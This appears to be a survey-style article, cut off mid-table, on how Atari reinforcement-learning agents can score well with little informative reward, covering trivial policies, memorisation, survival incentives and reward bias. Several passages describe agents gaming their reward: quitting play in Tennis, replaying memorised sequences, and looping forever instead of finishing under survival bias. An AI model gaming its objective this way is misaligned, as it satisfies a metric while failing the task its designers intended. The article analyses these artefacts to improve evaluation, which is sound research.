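# Atari games where agents score well with little or no informative reward

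## How Atari agents are rewarded and scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For more than a decade, the standard test of such agents has been a set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The reward in these games is the change in the game's score. Researchers call this the extrinsic reward because the environment supplies it. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself.

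Some agents play Atari games respectably without ever receiving the extrinsic reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents whose only reward was their own error in predicting the next screen. One of the games was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent learned to keep the ball in play and break bricks, although the experimenters used the score only to measure the result. (The digits of the score do appear on the Breakout screen, but no reward computed from them reached the agent.)

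If an agent can learn Breakout with no score at all, its success with a noisy score may have little to do with the score. This complicates the work of several groups that trained Atari agents on a deliberately corrupted score, found that the agents still played well, and took this as evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards. The strength of this objection depends on the game and on how experimenters reward, stop and score their agents.

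### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on an existing emulator of the console and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). Each frame is an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a single button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, though few games distinguish all of them at any one moment. The software reads the score from the emulated game and gives the agent the change since the last reading as its reward. An episode runs from a reset until the software detects that the game has ended or a time limit is reached. Some games need the time limit, such as Tennis, which an agent can prolong forever by never serving.

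The console produces 60 frames a second, and an agent rarely needs to choose an action that often, so the emulator repeats each action for several frames. Bellemare and colleagues used five frames, which gives 12 decisions a second, and ended every episode after five minutes. Later work mostly settled on four frames and a limit of 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. Reported training lengths are easy to misread because each agent step covers several frames. At four frames per step, 50 million steps are 200 million frames.

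Many games give the player several lives (five in Breakout), and experimenters have disagreed about whether losing one should end the episode. In the original benchmark, an episode ended only when the game ended. The deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 agent that made the benchmark famous, treated every lost life as the end of an episode during training. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) advise against this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, partly because it uses game-specific information (the life counter) and partly because later work found that it can hurt performance. The choice matters here because the end of an episode can give an agent information about how well it is doing even when the score does not.

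Machado and colleagues also addressed a second problem, which is that an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without reacting to the screen. This works because the console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always produce the same game. They used sticky actions, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with some probability instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game.

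### What the agent maximises

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, each weighted by how far off it is:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred decisions later than another counts for about 37% as much, and at four frames per decision a hundred decisions take less than seven seconds. Agents train to maximise a discounted sum, but the published score is undiscounted. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally do better this way than when they maximise the undiscounted sum directly.

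A value function estimates the return from following a policy from a given situation. An action-value function estimates the return from taking a given action in that situation and then following the policy. DQN learns action values. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest action value it estimates for the next screen. At the end of an episode, it uses only the reward, because no further reward can follow.

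Burda and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes PPO as letting the agent play for a while and then changing the network to make rewarded actions more likely.

### Reward clipping

The size of scores varies widely between Atari games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) lists average human scores of 14.6 in Pong and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. A learning algorithm whose settings suit rewards of one size may fail on rewards thousands of times larger. DQN addressed this by keeping only the sign of each reward, so gains become 1, losses become −1 and zero rewards stay 0.

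Clipping removes information from the reward even before anyone adds noise. In Breakout, bricks are worth one, four or seven points depending on the row, and a full wall of 108 bricks is worth 432 points. An agent trained on clipped rewards receives one point per brick, or 108 for the wall, so it has no reason to prefer the higher-value rows. It can still earn an excellent score, because it will hit every brick if it keeps the ball in play long enough. In a game where one rare reward is worth more than a hundred small ones, clipping could change which strategy is best.

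Unlike clipping, some methods keep large rewards larger than small ones. Bellemare and colleagues divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward the agent received. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, compress the estimated returns with a function close to a square root, which maps a return of 100 to about 9 and a return of 10,000 to about 99.

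### The human-normalised score

To compare results across games, researchers place each score on a scale that runs from random play to a human tester:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play averages 1.72 points and the human player 30.5, according to the table in *Atari-5*. The history of the game in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists an average of 168 for an early deep-learning agent. That is a normalised score of (168 − 1.72) / (30.5 − 1.72) = 5.78, or 578%. The highest possible score, 864, would be a normalised score of 2,996%.

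The percentages are less exact than they look, because at least two reference tables are in use. The one in *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists random and human scores of 1.6 and 27.9 for Breakout, which makes the same 168 points 633%. The origin of the more common table is also unclear. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) has matching figures and credits them to the DQN paper, but Aitchison and colleagues say theirs differ from the DQN paper's.

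The human baseline is also low, set by someone with about two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When scores are measured against human world records instead, no agent in that survey reaches an average of 80%.

A normalised score of zero means random play, but an agent can do better than that without learning anything. In Tennis, random play loses by 23.84 points and the human player by 8.3. An agent that never serves finishes with a score of 0, which counts as 153% of human performance. A positive normalised score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from its reward, and in a few games so is a score above 100%.

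### How well agents play now

Atari agents now score much higher than the early learners did. Aitchison and colleagues put the 2015 DQN at a median of 83% of the human score across the games it played. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual set, using 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did the same with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. In both cases the algorithm is the same for every game but has to train afresh on each one, as MIT Technology Review pointed out about Agent57.

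A program with no neural network has since reached the full 864 points in Breakout. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent write rules for playing the games and revise them when they failed. Across all 57 games, the median was 83% of the human score, compared with 80% and 98% for two standard versions of PPO. Weng ran the games without sticky actions, which makes them easier, and the comparison does not include the computation used by the coding agent.

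Agents still have plenty of room to improve under stricter test conditions. Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten games known for slow progress, with sticky actions, no information about lives and a single copy of the game to learn from. Wayfarer did better than earlier agents limited to a single copy, but its median score after 200 million frames was 69% of the human score, and no agent in the comparison, including Wayfarer, finished Pitfall! with a positive score. Some research has moved off the emulator altogether. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns by watching a screen through a camera and pushing a real joystick.

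### What "little informative reward" can mean

The hard games are hard largely because their rewards are sparse, but sparse rewards can still be informative. Lintunen and Machado estimate that an agent playing Private Eye needs about 600 correctly ordered decisions to obtain the gun, a key step in solving the case. An agent can learn a great deal about which behaviour was right from the few points it earns in a game like this, and would probably do badly without them. Rewards can be uninformative in three ways, which support quite different conclusions.

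Burda and colleagues gave their curiosity-driven agents no extrinsic reward at any point in training, so whatever the agents learned about Breakout did not come from being rewarded for the score. Such an experiment shows that agents can reach some level of play without this reward, but not what the reward would have added.

It can also be redundant: the agent receives the true score, but the score adds nothing to what the game's dynamics and endings already teach. Breakout comes close to this. Points come from hitting bricks, the ball has to come back before it can hit another, and missing it costs a life, so an agent that merely tries to stay alive will pick up points along the way. Weng's program gives an idea of how far that goes. An early version worked out where the ball would land and put the paddle there, without consulting the score as it played. It made 387 points, or 1,339% on the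 human-normalised scale. Then the ball settled into a loop that missed the remaining bricks, and the program could have returned it indefinitely for no further gain. The fix was a rule that shifted the paddle whenever no points had come for a long time, which raised the score to 507. So the reward did have something to add, but only at a level of play far beyond the human tester's. (It is not a clean case of playing without reward, since the coding agent saw the scores when it revised the program.)

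To tell whether the reward was redundant, researchers need a no-reward control as well as a good score. This control is a second training run in which the reward is constant, zero, random or negated and everything else stays the same.

Finally, some process can corrupt the reward by replacing its true value with another before the agent receives it. The result is called a perturbed reward. Suppose the clipped rewards 1 and −1 are swapped with probability p. The average reward the agent receives is then (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the true one. At p = 0.1, that is 80% of the true reward, with the same sign, so an agent that averages over enough experience can still tell good actions from bad. This is a reason to expect some tolerance of noise even when the reward is not redundant.

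An experiment can involve corruption and redundancy at once, which makes its scores hard to interpret without a no-reward control. Suppose an agent scores 400 with the true reward and 300 with the corrupted one. It seems to have kept three quarters of its performance. That is about right if the control scores 20. If the control scores 250, the true reward added only 150 points, and the corrupted reward preserved 50 of them.

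## Random and fixed-action play

The simplest agents use neither the score nor the screen. Bellemare and colleagues included three such policies in their original benchmark as a minimum standard for learning agents. Random picks a random action on every frame. Const holds one action for the whole episode. Perturb takes a fixed action with probability 0.95 and a random one otherwise. For both Const and Perturb, the published score in each game is the highest that any of the 18 fixed actions achieved.

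The five learning agents in the benchmark used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates action values as a weighted sum of features. Four agents used hand-designed features of the screen, such as which colours appear in which part of it, and the fifth used the console's memory. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes and then played 500 more without learning. The published scores average 30 such runs.

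A trivial policy had the best score in 15 of the 55 games. Const was best in nine, Perturb in four and Random in two. The other 40 games include Skiing, where the best learner tied with all three trivial policies at 0.

The table below lists the 15 games and, for each, the better score of two planners, programs that try out sequences of actions in a copy of the game before each move. The human scale is the trivial policy's human-normalised score, calculated with the reference values that Aitchison and colleagues list. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed the scale in the last column, where 0% is still random play but 100% is the human world record.

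| Game | Best trivial policy | Best learner | Best planner | Human scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | Const, 0 | −13.1 | 24.0 | 863% | no record |
| Tennis | Const, 0 | −0.1 | 2.8 | 153% | no record |
| Centipede | Const, 16,527 | 8,804 | 125,123 | 145% | 1.1% |
| Video Pinball | Random, 20,021 | 16,871 | 254,748 | 113% | under 0.1% |
| Ice Hockey | Const, −1 | −9.5 | 39.4 | 84% | 20% |
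| Freeway | Perturb, 22.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 | 76% | 59% |
| Demon Attack | Perturb, 776 | 521 | 28,159 | 34% | under 0.1% |
| Berzerk | Const, 670 | 501 | 554 | 22% | under 0.1% |
| Name This Game | Const, 3,080 | 2,500 | 15,410 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Road Runner | Const, 900 | 68 | 38,725 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Space Invaders | Perturb, 271 | 250 | 2,718 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Beam Rider | Const, 996 | 929 | 6,625 | 4% | under 0.1% |
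| Private Eye | Perturb, 1,947 | 684 | 100 | 3% | 1.9% |
| Asteroids | Random, 1,527 | 907 | 4,661 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Journey Escape | Const, 0 | −8,441 | 7,683 | no reference | 0.5% |

In eight of these games, the trivial policy beat every learner but reached only about a third of the human score or less. The learners of the time were weak at these eight, so the count of 15 overstates how many games a trivial policy plays respectably. The count also omits a few games that a trivial policy plays well. In Robotank, Const scored 17 points to the human player's 11.9, or 152% on the human scale, but one learner scored 28.7.

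Const and Perturb depend partly on the score, because the experimenters used it to choose the fixed action, but they needed very little score data. The emulator is deterministic, so one episode per action is enough to find the best Const policy. Testing all 18 actions takes at most 90 minutes of play, whereas each learner trained for up to 417 hours.

### When one action is nearly enough

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up the screen across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back. Random play scored 0.0 because it is equally likely to move the chicken up or down, so the chicken wanders near the bottom of the screen. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) notes that a random policy will almost surely earn nothing within 100,000 frames, and that pressing up more often than the other actions fixes this.

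Const scored 21.0 points in Freeway and Perturb scored 22.5. The winning action is almost certainly up, although it isn't listed in the benchmark. The human reference is 29.6, so Perturb's normalised score is (22.5 − 0.01) / (29.6 − 0.01), or 76%. The best learner scored 19.1 points, or 65%. Perturb may have scored slightly higher than Const because its occasional random actions would keep the chicken from meeting the same car at the same point on every crossing.

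The planners did far worse, scoring 0.0 and 0.4 points, even though they had a perfect simulator of the game. One of them searched every sequence of actions, but only about a third of a second ahead, which is much too short to complete a crossing. Freeway therefore has a very sparse reward but a very simple solution, which an agent will find if it happens to favour moving up early in training.

Training on the true score still gives better results in Freeway. In tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 32.2 points after 50 million frames, or 109% of the human score. Perturb's 22.5 points is about 70% of DQN's average. An agent that reaches 22 points after training on a corrupted score may have learned only which way to push the joystick.

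Centipede is a shooting game in which the targets move down the screen towards the player. Const scored 16,527, almost twice the best learner's score. This is a human-normalized score of 145%, based on reference scores of 2,090.87 for random play and 12,017 for humans. Const probably did well because the enemies move into the line of fire, so a player who keeps firing hits many of them without aiming.

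The Centipede figure is less reliable than the Freeway one. Repeating one action in a deterministic emulator always produces the same game, so 16,527 is the score of a single game, the best of 18. Perturb, whose random actions make every game different, averaged 8,937 points, or 69% of the human score. Const may have had a lucky game, or Perturb's random movements may have taken the player out of a safe position. Either way, 69% is the better estimate of what a nearly fixed action reliably scores in Centipede.

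### When it pays not to play

Bad players lose points in Tennis, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and Journey Escape. Random play lost Tennis by 24.0 points, Double Dunk (a basketball game) by 15.6 and Ice Hockey by 14.8, and finished Journey Escape with −18,202. Const scored 0 in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape by taking no action, as Bellemare and colleagues point out. An Ice Hockey match continues whether or not the player acts, but Const lost by only one goal.

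In Tennis, all five learners found the same solution, which was to stop playing. They scored between −0.2 and −0.1, far above random play and just below doing nothing. They did learn this from reward, because they lost points when they played. Winning a point in Tennis takes a long series of correct actions, while avoiding the loss of one takes almost no skill, so an agent that explores at random receives many penalties and hardly any gains. Later agents with better features didn't achieve positive scores either. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports Tennis scores between −0.2 and 0.0.

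Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do nothing in Pitfall! as well. This outcome has persisted in much stronger agents. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists two that score 999,999 in Road Runner, where the human reference is 7,845, but finish Pitfall! with −4.3 and −1 points.

The percentages for these games can be misleading when the random and human reference scores are close. In Double Dunk the random reference is −18.55 and the human reference is −16.4, a gap of 2.15 points, so each point is worth 47 percentage points. Const reached 863% just by not losing, and the best learner lost by 13.1 points but still scored 253% of human performance. The gap in Ice Hockey is about 12 points, so its 84% is more meaningful.

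### Video Pinball

Random play averaged 20,021 points in Video Pinball, more than all five learners and the human reference of 17,668. Holding one action earned only 705, and Perturb earned 9,528. These scores suggest that the flippers must keep moving to return the ball, but their timing matters little for a modest score because the ball earns points on its own as it bounces around the table.

A normalised score is close to meaningless here, since published tables disagree about what random play scores:

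| Reference table | Random | Human | Gap | Normalised score of 20,021 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitchison and colleagues | 0 | 17,668 | 17,668 | 113% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 15,721 | 17,668 | 1,947 | 221% |
| *Turning Sand to Gold* | 20,452 | 15,641 | −4,811 | 9% |

The value of 0 comes from a table in *Agent57* (2020) and looks like a missing entry, because two other measurements were between 15,000 and 21,000 points. In the reference scores from *Turning Sand to Gold*, the human player scored lower than random play, so the denominator is negative and better play produces a lower percentage. Kapturowski and colleagues report that Agent57 scored 885,718 after 90 billion frames, which would be about −18,000% on that scale.

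They also report that it scored 18,042 after one billion frames. With a random-play reference score of 0, this counts as 102% of human performance, but it is lower than the score Bellemare and colleagues measured for random play. An agent that has learned nothing useful can therefore get a "human-level" result in Video Pinball.

### Where trivial policies fail

In many other games, a trivial policy earns almost nothing. The best trivial score was −20.8 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. It was 0.3 in Montezuma's Revenge (human reference 4,753) and 0 in Venture (human reference 1,188). In Breakout, Const made only 3 points, or 4% of the human score, so the agents that play Breakout well without its score must be reacting to the ball.

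Even when trivial policies score low, an agent may not be able to learn from the reward. The best learner scored 10.7 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 66 in Venture, and lost Pong by 19. But in some games the reward made a large difference even to these simple learners. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, the best trivial policy scored 2 points and the best learner scored 3,365. In Kung-Fu Master the scores were 578 and 19,544, a rise from 1% to 86% of the human score. If an agent does well in Kung-Fu Master after training on a noisy reward, fixed or random actions cannot explain its score.

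The planners show how much room the trivial policies leave. At least one of them beat every learner and every trivial policy in 49 of the 55 games. The stronger planner, called UCT, extends its search furthest along the sequences that have paid off so far. It won Pong by 21 points, and made 364 points in Breakout and 22,610 in Zaxxon. Once planners enter the comparison, a trivial policy is best in only three games: Freeway, Private Eye and Berzerk. (The planners had an advantage no learner had, since they could save the game, test a move and go back. They took about 15 seconds over each move.)

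Bellemare and colleagues proposed a scale that would make these comparisons routine. They collected the scores of 37 trivial policies (Random, plus one Const and one Perturb policy for each of the 18 actions) and set the worst score to 0 and the best to 1. An agent that scores above 1 does better than every trivial policy. In Freeway, their best learner scores 0.85, and DQN's 32.2 points convert to 1.43. Most later work instead reports human-normalised scores, which don't distinguish beating random play from beating a fixed action.

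### What counts as a respectable score

In Seaquest, a submarine game, how well an agent seems to play depends heavily on which human it is compared with. Bellemare and colleagues had someone who had never played an Atari game try five of them. This person averaged 156 points in Seaquest, and Perturb scored 451, nearly three times as many. Perturb's score is only 0.9% when measured against the usual human reference of 42,055, and 0.04% against the world record of 999,999.

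Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the usual reference is too weak to support claims of superhuman play. On the human scale, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the best agents of 2019, had a median of about 200% on the human scale but only 4.2% on the record scale. Later agents have passed some of the records. In Robotank, where the record is 76, *Learnable Behavior Control* lists scores of 113.4 and 144.

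Most of the trivial policies' successes disappear on the record scale. Centipede falls from 145% to 1.1%, and Video Pinball falls to almost zero. In Freeway, Perturb still gets 59% of the way from random play to the record of 38. No other trivial score is much above 20%, excluding Skiing, where the 2013 scores are not comparable with later ones, and games without a record. The weaker human reference is still the relevant one for judging whether an agent has learned from its reward, because published claims of human-level play usually rest on it.

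The time limit also affects the comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro a good agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to the time allowed and is six times higher with a 30-minute limit than with a five-minute one. The human records took several hours of play. A short limit therefore lowers the scores of strong players but not of a policy that loses all its lives in the first minute, which makes trivial policies look better by comparison. The limit can also change which skill a game tests. According to Aitchison and colleagues, a short limit in Demon Attack forces the agent to take risks to score quickly, while a long one makes staying alive more important. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no time limit except a rule that ends the episode after five minutes without reward.

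Every human-scale percentage given here for a trivial policy combines a 2013 score with reference scores that other researchers obtained under different conditions. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes the 100% mark as the level of a professional games tester, and says that DQN's scores on that scale came from 30 episodes with different starting conditions. Const, by contrast, started from the same frame every time.

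Scores for random play ought to agree but often do not, which gives an idea of how much such differences matter. In Atlantis, Bellemare and colleagues measured 33,058 points for random play, while the later reference is 12,850. By that reference, the earlier score reaches 125% of the human score. In Crazy Climber the earlier score is the lower one, at 2,335 points in 2013 compared with 10,781 in the later table. One possible cause is that the 2013 agent chose a new action on every frame, which produces jittery movement. A random agent that holds each action for several frames will travel further.

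When the 2013 random-play scores replace the later ones as the reference, Freeway stays at 76% and Tennis at 153%, while Centipede rises from 145% to 149% and Ice Hockey from 84% to 88%. Double Dunk falls from 863% to −1,950% because random play in 2013 scored slightly better than the human reference. The results for Freeway, Tennis and Ice Hockey are therefore fairly solid, as is the Centipede result, except that it depends on a single game. The results for Double Dunk, Video Pinball and Atlantis depend mostly on the choice of reference.

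### The Brute and sticky actions

The Brute, which Machado and colleagues describe in detail, also plays well without reacting to the screen, but it relies on the game being deterministic. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the reward that followed. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to know exactly what a sequence is worth. The Brute replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserts a random action, and keeps the change if the score improves. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning agent of the time in 45 of 55 games.

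The Brute shows that the emulator was predictable, but not that the reward was uninformative, because the Brute chooses between action sequences only by score. In Freeway, a trivial policy scored 22.5 points, but the Brute scored 1.1 after 50 million frames, because random changes to a sequence hardly ever complete a crossing, so the Brute rarely finds a better-scoring sequence to select.

Sticky actions expose this kind of memorisation. In the recommended setting, the probability of a repeated action is 0.25 on each frame. A new action takes effect on time in three cases out of four and is at least two frames late in one case out of 16. If a memorised sequence contains ten changes of action, the chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Machado and colleagues trained three agents with and without sticky actions:

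| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute fell to about the level of random play in all five games, while DQN's scores hardly changed. The third agent, an improved Sarsa(λ) learner, lost between 1% and 19% of its score. Researchers still use sticky actions to test for memorisation. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trains policies in the deterministic game and then evaluates them with sticky actions, on the reasoning that a memorised sequence would fail badly and a sound policy would lose only part of its score.

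Sticky actions do not affect Const, however, because repeating the previous action changes nothing when the agent always chooses the same one. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) says that sticky actions can rule out trivial policies that ignore the screen, particularly when combined with a random number of idle frames at the start of each episode. The idle frames could well change Const's result in Centipede, where its score comes from one particular playthrough. They have no effect in Freeway, according to Machado and colleagues, so an agent that only holds the joystick up would still score about 21 points with both precautions in place.

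## Staying alive as a substitute for the score

To play Breakout well, an agent has to follow the ball, and it can learn to do this without the score. If an agent receives the same reward on every step and nothing after the episode ends, it can raise its return only by changing how long the episode lasts. In a game where an agent has to play well to survive for long, this constant reward may be enough for it to learn to play well.

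### What a constant reward teaches

Suppose the agent receives a constant reward c on each step of an episode that lasts T steps. Its return is a geometric sum:

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

As T grows, γ^T shrinks and the fraction gets larger in size. If c is positive, longer episodes have higher returns, so the agent learns to stay alive. If c is negative, longer episodes cost more, so it learns to end them quickly. With c = 0, every episode is worth 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Only the sign of c affects which policy is best. (A positive c is a survival bonus, and noise can create one by accident if it adds a positive amount to the reward on average.)

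The same return can be written as c/(1 − γ) − γ^T c/(1 − γ). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty for the episode ending, and it shrinks the later that happens. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step therefore has the same effect as a single penalty of 100 for dying and no other reward.

An agent such as DQN learns these values backwards from the end. With a reward of c = 1 per decision, the last action before the end has a value of 1, the action before it has a value of 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and so on. A position ten decisions from the end is worth 9.6, one 100 decisions away 63.4, one 500 decisions away 99.3, and one from which the agent never dies 100. Because the values rise with distance from death, the agent chooses actions that keep it further from dying. The values change quickly near the end and hardly at all further out. At 15 decisions a second, 500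 decisions take 33 seconds, so the agent learns to avoid mistakes that kill it within about half a minute but learns very little about mistakes that take longer to kill it.

All of this depends on the end-of-episode signal. Without it, the game still resets after a death, but the agent treats the first screen of the new game as the next step of the old one. The reward never stops, so every policy has the same return, c/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example. Dying at once is then worth as much as playing perfectly, and the reward gives the agent no information about how to play. A no-reward control that uses a positive constant and keeps the signal therefore measures what an agent can learn from survival. To measure play with no information at all, the experimenter has to set the constant to zero or hide the signal.

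The incentive to avoid a miss also depends on whether the episode ends with each lost life or only when the game ends. Suppose each of the five lives in Breakout lasts 200 decisions. If every lost life ends the episode, the agent loses all future reward when it misses a ball. If only the end of the game counts, losing the first life lowers the expected return from 99.996 to 99.97, because the end is still 800 decisions away. A miss reduces the return substantially only on the last life, by about 87 out of a possible 100.

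### Why it works in Breakout

Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout. They add that an agent with negative rewards tries to end the episode as fast as it can. They make these points to justify withholding the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity-driven agents. They do not report a score for an agent trained on the +1 reward, or specify whether death means a lost life or the end of the game.

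The rules of Breakout make the remark plausible. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) explain in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that the ball breaks a brick each time the paddle returns it, whichever way it goes. An agent that keeps the ball in play twice as long will therefore break roughly twice as many bricks. Survival gives the agent little reason to aim, but for most of the game it doesn't need to. The link between survival and score weakens when few bricks are left and the ball can bounce around without hitting any, as happened to Weng's program, but by then a player's score is far above the human level.

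Toromanoff and colleagues mention that Breakout does not begin until the player presses the Fire button, and that agents can waste a long time by not pressing it. An agent rewarded only for survival would do best by never pressing it, because it would lose no lives and get the full return of 100. A beginner who launches the ball and loses a life 50 decisions later gets 39.5 if the lost life ends the episode. Ending the episode after five minutes without points would not help, because five minutes is 4,500 decisions and the discount reduces anything that far off to practically zero. A random agent will launch the ball almost immediately, since half of the 18 actions press the button, and it may never discover that waiting is safer. But the +1 reward leads reliably to good play only if the software launches the ball by itself.

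The best measurements of how much episode endings contribute to learning come from agents that also received the score. Roderick and colleagues trained DQN on Breakout and Seaquest, ending episodes either at each lost life or only when the game ended. In Breakout, the agent with the extra endings improved much faster at first. The other agent caught up about halfway through training, although its scores varied more. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and more moving objects, the agent with the extra endings stayed well ahead throughout.

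Their explanation is that almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so an agent should avoid, above all else, any event that rules out further reward. Training on the score therefore also teaches the agent to survive, and would still do so if noise made the individual points unreliable.

It is less clear how much the life signal helps in general. Roderick and colleagues call it essential for matching DQN's published scores, while Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can hurt performance. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without the life signal, the median score on their world-record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. They also added sticky actions and allowed all 18 actions in every game, so we don't know how much of the drop came from removing the life signal.

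### An experiment that hid the endings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a practical reason to worry about this. They wanted to find out whether an agent could learn a task from human judgements alone. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. A network learned to predict a reward for each moment, so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

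P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The agent then trained on the predicted reward and never received the real one.

The researchers found that endings encode information about the task even when the agent cannot observe the reward. An agent that learned to avoid dying might have seemed to learn from the contractors when it had really learned from the endings. They therefore withheld both lost lives and episode ends from their Atari agents. The games still reset, but the agents experienced them as one continuous episode. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen, along with the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. (Their list of training settings does include lost lives as episode ends, which presumably applies to the comparison agents that trained on the true score.)

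The constant-reward formula suggests another reason to hide episode endings from the agent. When two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the predicted reward at every moment changes R₁ and R₂ equally, so P stays the same. Human comparisons therefore cannot determine whether the predicted rewards are positive or negative on average. If the agent knew when episodes ended, this arbitrary constant would determine whether it tried to live or to die. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons do not determine the level of the rewards, and they shift the average to zero.

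Their agents could still learn to survive, but only from the feedback. The team told contractors that a clip in which the player dies is definitely bad. In other runs, a program replaced the contractors and chose whichever clip earned more points. In those runs, the team replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

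The tests covered seven games. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q*bert they eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout (64% on the human-normalised scale), or 50 (168%) with enough comparisons.

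Human feedback, with 5,500 comparisons per game, usually worked as well as the program's feedback or slightly worse. The agent trained on human feedback failed to beat the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it did better than the agent trained on the true score. The agent trained on the true score rarely passed a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run.

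These results show that agents can learn to play without seeing any endings if they have another source of information. They do not show how much the endings would have added, because the team did not report results for the same agents with the endings visible. The agents remained below ordinary reinforcement learning in two games, including Breakout. The Breakout result would be expected if endings provide much of the information in that game, but errors in the predicted reward could also explain it.

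### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent copies recorded expert behaviour, ran into the same problem. In a common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert. The agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D. Researchers have calculated this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log(D), which is always negative.

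*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows how the positive version can prevent an agent from finishing a task. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other, and the agent is one move from completing the task, which ends the episode. Completing it earns R once. If the agent instead alternates forever between wrong and expert moves, starting with a wrong one, it earns R on every second step. This loop has a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and nearly 50 times the return at γ = 0.99. This problem is called survival bias. The negative version has the opposite fault, termination bias, in which the agent learns to end the episode by any means.

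As a remedy, Jena and colleagues propose a neutral reward, log(D) − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. The loop then alternates between losing R and gaining R, and gives less total reward than finishing. If the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert at all, D is always 0.5 and each formula gives a constant reward per step, which is 0.69 for the positive formula, −0.69 for the negative one and 0 for the neutral one.

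The researchers tried the two non-zero constants as controls in five small grid worlds. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent completed the task, over three training runs with 20 attempts each.

| Grid world | What ends the episode | Constant 0.69 | Positive, learned | Constant −0.69 | Negative, learned | Neutral, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
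| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors | 0% | 0% | 38% | 93% | 97% |
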